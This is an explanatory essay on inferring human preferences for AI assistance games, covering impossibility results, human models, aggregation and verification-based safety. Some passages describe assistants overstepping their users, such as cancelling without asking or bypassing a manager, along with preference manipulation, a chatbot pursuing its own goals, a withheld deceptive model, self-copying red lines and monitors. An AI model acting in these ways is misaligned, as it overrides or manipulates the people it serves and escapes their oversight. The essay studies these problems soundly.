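An assistant usually learns more about a person's goal by watching for longer, but no amount of watching can separate what the person wants from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that behaviour depends on both, and an observer sees only the behaviour. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward R acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −R.

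### Wants and mistakes that explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if together they produce her policy. They assume that the observer already knows her full policy, so watching her for longer, or in new situations, would add nothing.

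Suppose Ana eats salad for lunch from Monday to Thursday and cake on Friday. All of these explanations fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good health and an occasional treat | Sensibly, with some lapses |
| Bad health and no treats | The reverse of sensibly, so she defeats her own aims |
| Whatever she eats that day, for its own sake | She takes the lunch with the highest immediate reward |
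| Anything except what she eats that day | She takes the lunch with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | She follows her weekly menu whatever she wants |

The paper's first theorem generalises the last row. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward. A machine that accepts all these possibilities can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible loss. Suppose a drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1. A machine that serves coffee might lose 2 points, if coffee is worth −1 and tea is worth 1. If it tosses a coin instead, it can still lose 1 point on average.

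When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation. Every explanation that fits must reproduce Ana's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The explanations in the last three rows need only that program and a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as possible. The explanation in the second row is the first with two minus signs added.

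A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would include a great many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that no short account exists, because nobody has formally defined "sensible".

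The tie between an explanation and its reverse doesn't depend on that conjecture, but it is only approximate. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits would favour the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. But which one is shorter depends on the programming language, and Ana's behaviour doesn't determine which language to use.

An assistant that took the reversed explanations seriously would have no reason to defer. If it considers a user equally likely to be a perfect maximiser or a perfect minimiser, and equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, then after she chooses coffee, the probability that she prefers it is still 50%. In the subscription example from the off-switch game, this assistant would expect her to decide wrongly half the time. Waiting would be worth 8 − 14 × 0.5 = 1 point, less than the 2 points from cancelling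 at once, so the assistant would bypass her.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs it can't get from observation alone about what people value or how well they choose. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. Rational and Boltzmann-rational human models are normative assumptions too. The impossibility result therefore doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the human's choices are good for her.

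An observer can learn a lot from a modest assumption, such as that what people say about their own choices is right nine times out of ten. If Ana says she is glad she ate the salad, the odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the sensible explanation over its reverse. Five independent remarks would make them 59,049 to 1. Without the assumption, her remarks would just be more behaviour to explain, because a person who defeats her own aims might also say the opposite of what she means.

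Remarks like these are less reliable than the calculation implies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. An observer using such judgments would have to decide which to trust.

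*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning they make good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A machine that assumes this can recognise the goal behind a failed plan, and it gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. If a chess player blunders after five seconds' thought, for example, the machine treats the move as weak evidence that the player wants to lose.

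Resource rationality may rule out the reversed explanations, but only because it assumes that people use their thinking to pursue their own goals, which is itself a normative assumption. Limits on thinking don't rule them out, because a perfect minimiser has to think just as hard as a perfect maximiser. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it equates human goals with evolution's, but this objection applies only to versions that explain biases as the best choices for our ancestors' environment.

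### What a human model leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even after a designer has chosen a human model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly how much remains for the most common models, including perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality.

Mistakes can make behaviour more informative. If someone always picks her favourite drink, and that is coffee, her choices don't show whether she prefers tea or water. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values coffee at 2, tea at 1 and water at 0 picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. From these frequencies, an observer who knows β can work out that the person values coffee one point more than tea, and tea one point more than water.

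Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on where an action leads, which reveals ambiguity that earlier analyses missed. Suppose an assistant infers from a driver's choices that a mountain road is worth 8 to her on average and the motorway is worth 5. Snow blocks the mountain road one day in ten. The average of 8 fits a clear journey worth 10 and a blocked one worth −10, but it also fits both being worth 8. If snow starts to block the road every other day, its average value falls to 0 in the first case and stays at 8 in the second. An assistant with data only from the milder season cannot know which road to recommend, however much data it has. Watching the driver in both seasons would resolve this ambiguity, and earlier research that Skalse and Abate cite confirms that combining several environments reduces ambiguity.

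This assumes that the human model is right, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Some errors are harmless if there is plenty of data. If someone picks coffee over tea 73% of the time, an observer that assumes β = 1 concludes that she prefers coffee by one point, and one that assumes β = 2 concludes that she prefers it by half a point, but both would serve her coffee.

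An error about how people value the future can do more damage. Suppose a person with a daily discount factor of 0.98 accepts 60 points in return for a chore that costs her 1 point every day from now on. To her, the chore costs 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 points in total. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would calculate a total of 100, so it would infer from her acceptance that the chore costs her at most 0.6 points a day. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor makes the observer underestimate the daily cost by at least 40%. Much of the behavioural research that Skalse and Abate cite finds that people don't discount at a constant rate.

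The observer may also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. If it sees her buy instant coffee and doesn't know that the shop has run out of fresh, it will conclude that she prefers instant. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

These results count against using a simple formula to infer everything a person values from her behaviour, but inference can still be useful. Chan and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate also cite, found that errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the human improved. Designers can therefore make progress without a perfect model, but they need some way to tell how good theirs is.

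### People without a single reward function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether there is a true reward to infer. In their example, someone must choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither country to the other without being indifferent between them.

If she were indifferent between the two countries, a slightly higher salary in the democratic one would decide the matter. If the options are incomparable, she may still be unable to choose. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the democratic country the same value as the other country at either salary, although she clearly prefers the higher salary.

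A reward function that scores each state separately can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes a record of the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty. A machine that learns which option someone preferred but not why may extend that preference to new situations in ways that person would reject.

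Spizzirri (2025) makes a similar objection to Russell in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. This is true of the original game, but a machine can still defer under uncertainty when the person has no single utility function, as it does in Benavoli and colleagues' game with incomparable options.

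Spizzirri replies to proposals of this sort that a system still has to act, so it must weight the values somehow, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and that asking every time is impractical. Having to ask is hardly a problem when someone is choosing a country, since such decisions are rare and she would want to make them herself. The objection is stronger for Spizzirri's example of a content moderation system, which must repeatedly balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

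Spizzirri's other main argument is that AI changes what our concepts mean. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. It later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, a distinction the developers never had to make. An assistant that kept learning could ask which they wanted, but only if its prior allowed for both meanings. Spizzirri proposes instead a system whose values keep developing through interaction and never become a fixed target. The paper leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, so its criticism of fixed objectives is stronger than its case for a replacement.

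Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a less radical alternative. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price, but argue that a general assistant should follow standards for its role that people have agreed on. Under these standards, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to harm others. It still has to learn each user's preferences. Value uncertainty would then be one part of good assistance rather than its whole definition, and designers would also have to get the standards right.

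### Preferences that change

The reward parameter θ is fixed in the original assistance game, but people's preferences change as they learn, reflect, adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up something new.

Suppose a user gets 6 points of value a day from long articles and only 2 from short videos. An assistant could gradually change her tastes until videos were worth 9. If it goes by her present preferences, it should leave her tastes alone, because 6 is more than 2, but if it goes by her future ones, it should change them, because 9 is more than 6. Neither rule is always right, since the same numbers could describe a teacher who helps a pupil learn to love opera.

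A change in preferences is easier to deal with when the user has only learned more about what she has always enjoyed, because the assistant can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This doesn't help when her informed preferences themselves change, or when she has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a designer would then need to distinguish legitimate influences from illegitimate ones, which nobody has a clear way to do.

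In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) called the plasticity of human preferences one of the major philosophical problems for his approach. He wants to avoid machines that satisfy people's preferences by manipulating those preferences, and he reported some progress in understanding the problem but no solution. The theorems about assistance games with a fixed θ don't rule out such manipulation, because preferences in those games can't change.

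### Many people with conflicting preferences

The usual argument for adding up people's preferences comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose every person's preferences, and the machine's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the machine does too. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

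U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each possibility equally likely.

But equal weights mean little unless the utilities have a common scale, and behaviour doesn't provide one. Suppose two housemates would each gain 3 points from loud music and a third would lose 5. The total is +1, so the machine plays it. Doubling all of the third housemate's numbers wouldn't change any choice she makes for herself, but it would make the total −4. An assistant with one user can safely leave the scale of her reward function undetermined, but with these three users the scale determines whether the music plays.

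Voting avoids the problem of scale by ignoring how much people care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that RLHF with many raters is equivalent to a Borda count, which scores each option by its position in every rater's ranking. With only two options, this is a majority vote. If three raters slightly prefer an answer with a demeaning joke and two find it deeply hurtful, that answer wins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an answer could harm, or letting some people veto it, as copyright holders might veto copying. They would rather have different AI systems follow different standards, negotiated by the people concerned, than have a single system maximise everyone's combined preferences.

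In his talk, Russell listed the existence of many people among the unsolved problems. He was more hopeful about many machines, and described a "folk theorem", not yet formulated or proved, that machines trying to solve the same assistance game would not interfere with one another. Agrawal and colleagues' later example of two advertising assistants that both bypass their manager suggests that any such theorem would need careful conditions.

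### From the game to the network

Even if people had one stable reward function and a machine could infer it, a proof about an assistance game would not automatically apply to a trained system. In the talk, Russell said he aims to find a mathematical problem such that people are certain to be happy with the result however well the machine solves it. He thinks assistance games qualify "under certain assumptions". The proofs concern machines that solve the game, so someone still has to show that a particular neural network does so.

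The two Berkeley projects illustrate the gap. The guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues applies to idealised players. Laidlaw and colleagues have a network that helps real people, but they have no theorem about what it will do.

Small errors in a network's value estimates can make it depart from the best policy, even when the theorem describes that policy correctly. When the subscription user has a 1% chance of needing her records, waiting is worth only 0.3 points more than cancelling at once, so a network that underestimates the value of waiting by half a point will cancel without asking.

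Training may also produce a system with different goals. Russell argues that language models learn human goals by imitating human text, and then pursue those goals for themselves instead of helping people with theirs. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. Pursuing human goals for itself is the opposite of what his first principle requires of a machine, and a proof about assistance games can't rule out this behavior in a machine trained another way.

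Testing can provide evidence that a system is safe, but it can't prove it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene. This result only weakly supports the conclusion that the car fails less than once in a million miles, since a car that failed exactly that often would have a 37% chance of passing the test. To reduce this chance to 5%, the car would have to cover three million miles. Even then, the result would apply only to similar conditions, and other drivers might start behaving differently around self-driving cars.

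### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, Skalse and Zhi-Xuan, propose a family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification within the world model. The off-switch theorem has counterparts to all three:

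| | Guaranteed safe AI | Off-switch theorem |
|---|---|---|
| World model | All relevant future effects of the system | One decision and a rational human who knows what the action is worth |
| Specification | Limits on harm, ideally set by society | Waiting is worth at least as much as the alternatives |
| Verifier | Checks a particular system | A proof about any assistant with correct beliefs that maximises expected reward |

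The important difference is in the last row. Guaranteed safe AI requires no assumption about how developers built the system, because the verifier has to check the system itself or its outputs.

The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

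Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to understand and highly accurate. They suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. In the subscription example, a designer might assume only that the user errs at most 20% of the time. Waiting is then worth at least 8 − 14 × 0.2 = 5.2, so it always beats acting. A wider set is more likely to include the user's actual behaviour, but the proof then guarantees less. If the set included a user who always decides wrongly, waiting could be worth as little as −6.

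Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, however complicated the world is, because an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world. The verifier's conclusions depend on the world model, but this argument doesn't establish that people could understand or check it. Better automated theorem proving would make verification easier, but it wouldn't make the world model more accurate.

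The paper suggests that designers could base the specification on an assistance game and require the AI to be provably beneficial to the human. It warns that this would bring in most of the problems of learning rewards, including ambiguity and sensitivity to the human model. Many specifications avoid these problems because they don't mention values, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens, or that a program translates code from C to Rust without changing what the code does. A system must also be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising, unlike an assistant that maximises a person's reward.

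### "Provably beneficial" in 2025 and 2026

Russell still calls for proof, but he has become more specific about what developers should prove. In his 2024 talk, he said that "safe" is too general to define because it depends on context and culture. He instead proposed red lines, such as an AI copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not cross these lines, and computer hardware would run only software that comes with a proof the hardware can check. Copying is easier to define than advising terrorists, because whether an answer about biology helps a terrorist depends on who is asking and what they already know.

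In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, Russell said companies must prove that advanced AI is safe and benefits people. He added that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft. His Berkeley research centre still advocates "provably beneficial" systems, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

He appeared to go further in the autumn, after OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said it was impossible to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want. He also regretted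 introducing the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014.

This is consistent with assistance games. Russell has always proposed a machine that is uncertain about what people want, and the objections about inference and incomplete preferences give him further reasons to avoid one that is certain. But they also make it harder to prove that an uncertain machine is beneficial, since the proof needs a model of the human and a definition of benefit. In the same interview, Russell called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, and criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development instead. Such a certificate would have to apply to the finished system, but the theorems about assistance games do not.

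Other researchers are looking for guarantees that designers can build in from the start. RESI, the nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, plans to define safety objectives precisely and work out what can and can't be achieved under explicit assumptions, much as cryptographers do. It expects some results to be proofs of impossibility.

Spizzirri reports one such result from a companion paper. If a system stops learning before release and people monitor it only through a proxy for human values, nobody can guarantee that it will stay aligned in every situation. The Minecraft assistant is a partial exception, because it keeps updating its beliefs about the house even though its network no longer changes. Spizzirri would not consider this enough, since what the assistant learns disappears when the session ends. The result is less of an obstacle to Russell's clearest red lines,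 because a monitor can check whether a program has copied itself by looking for the copy, without needing such a proxy.
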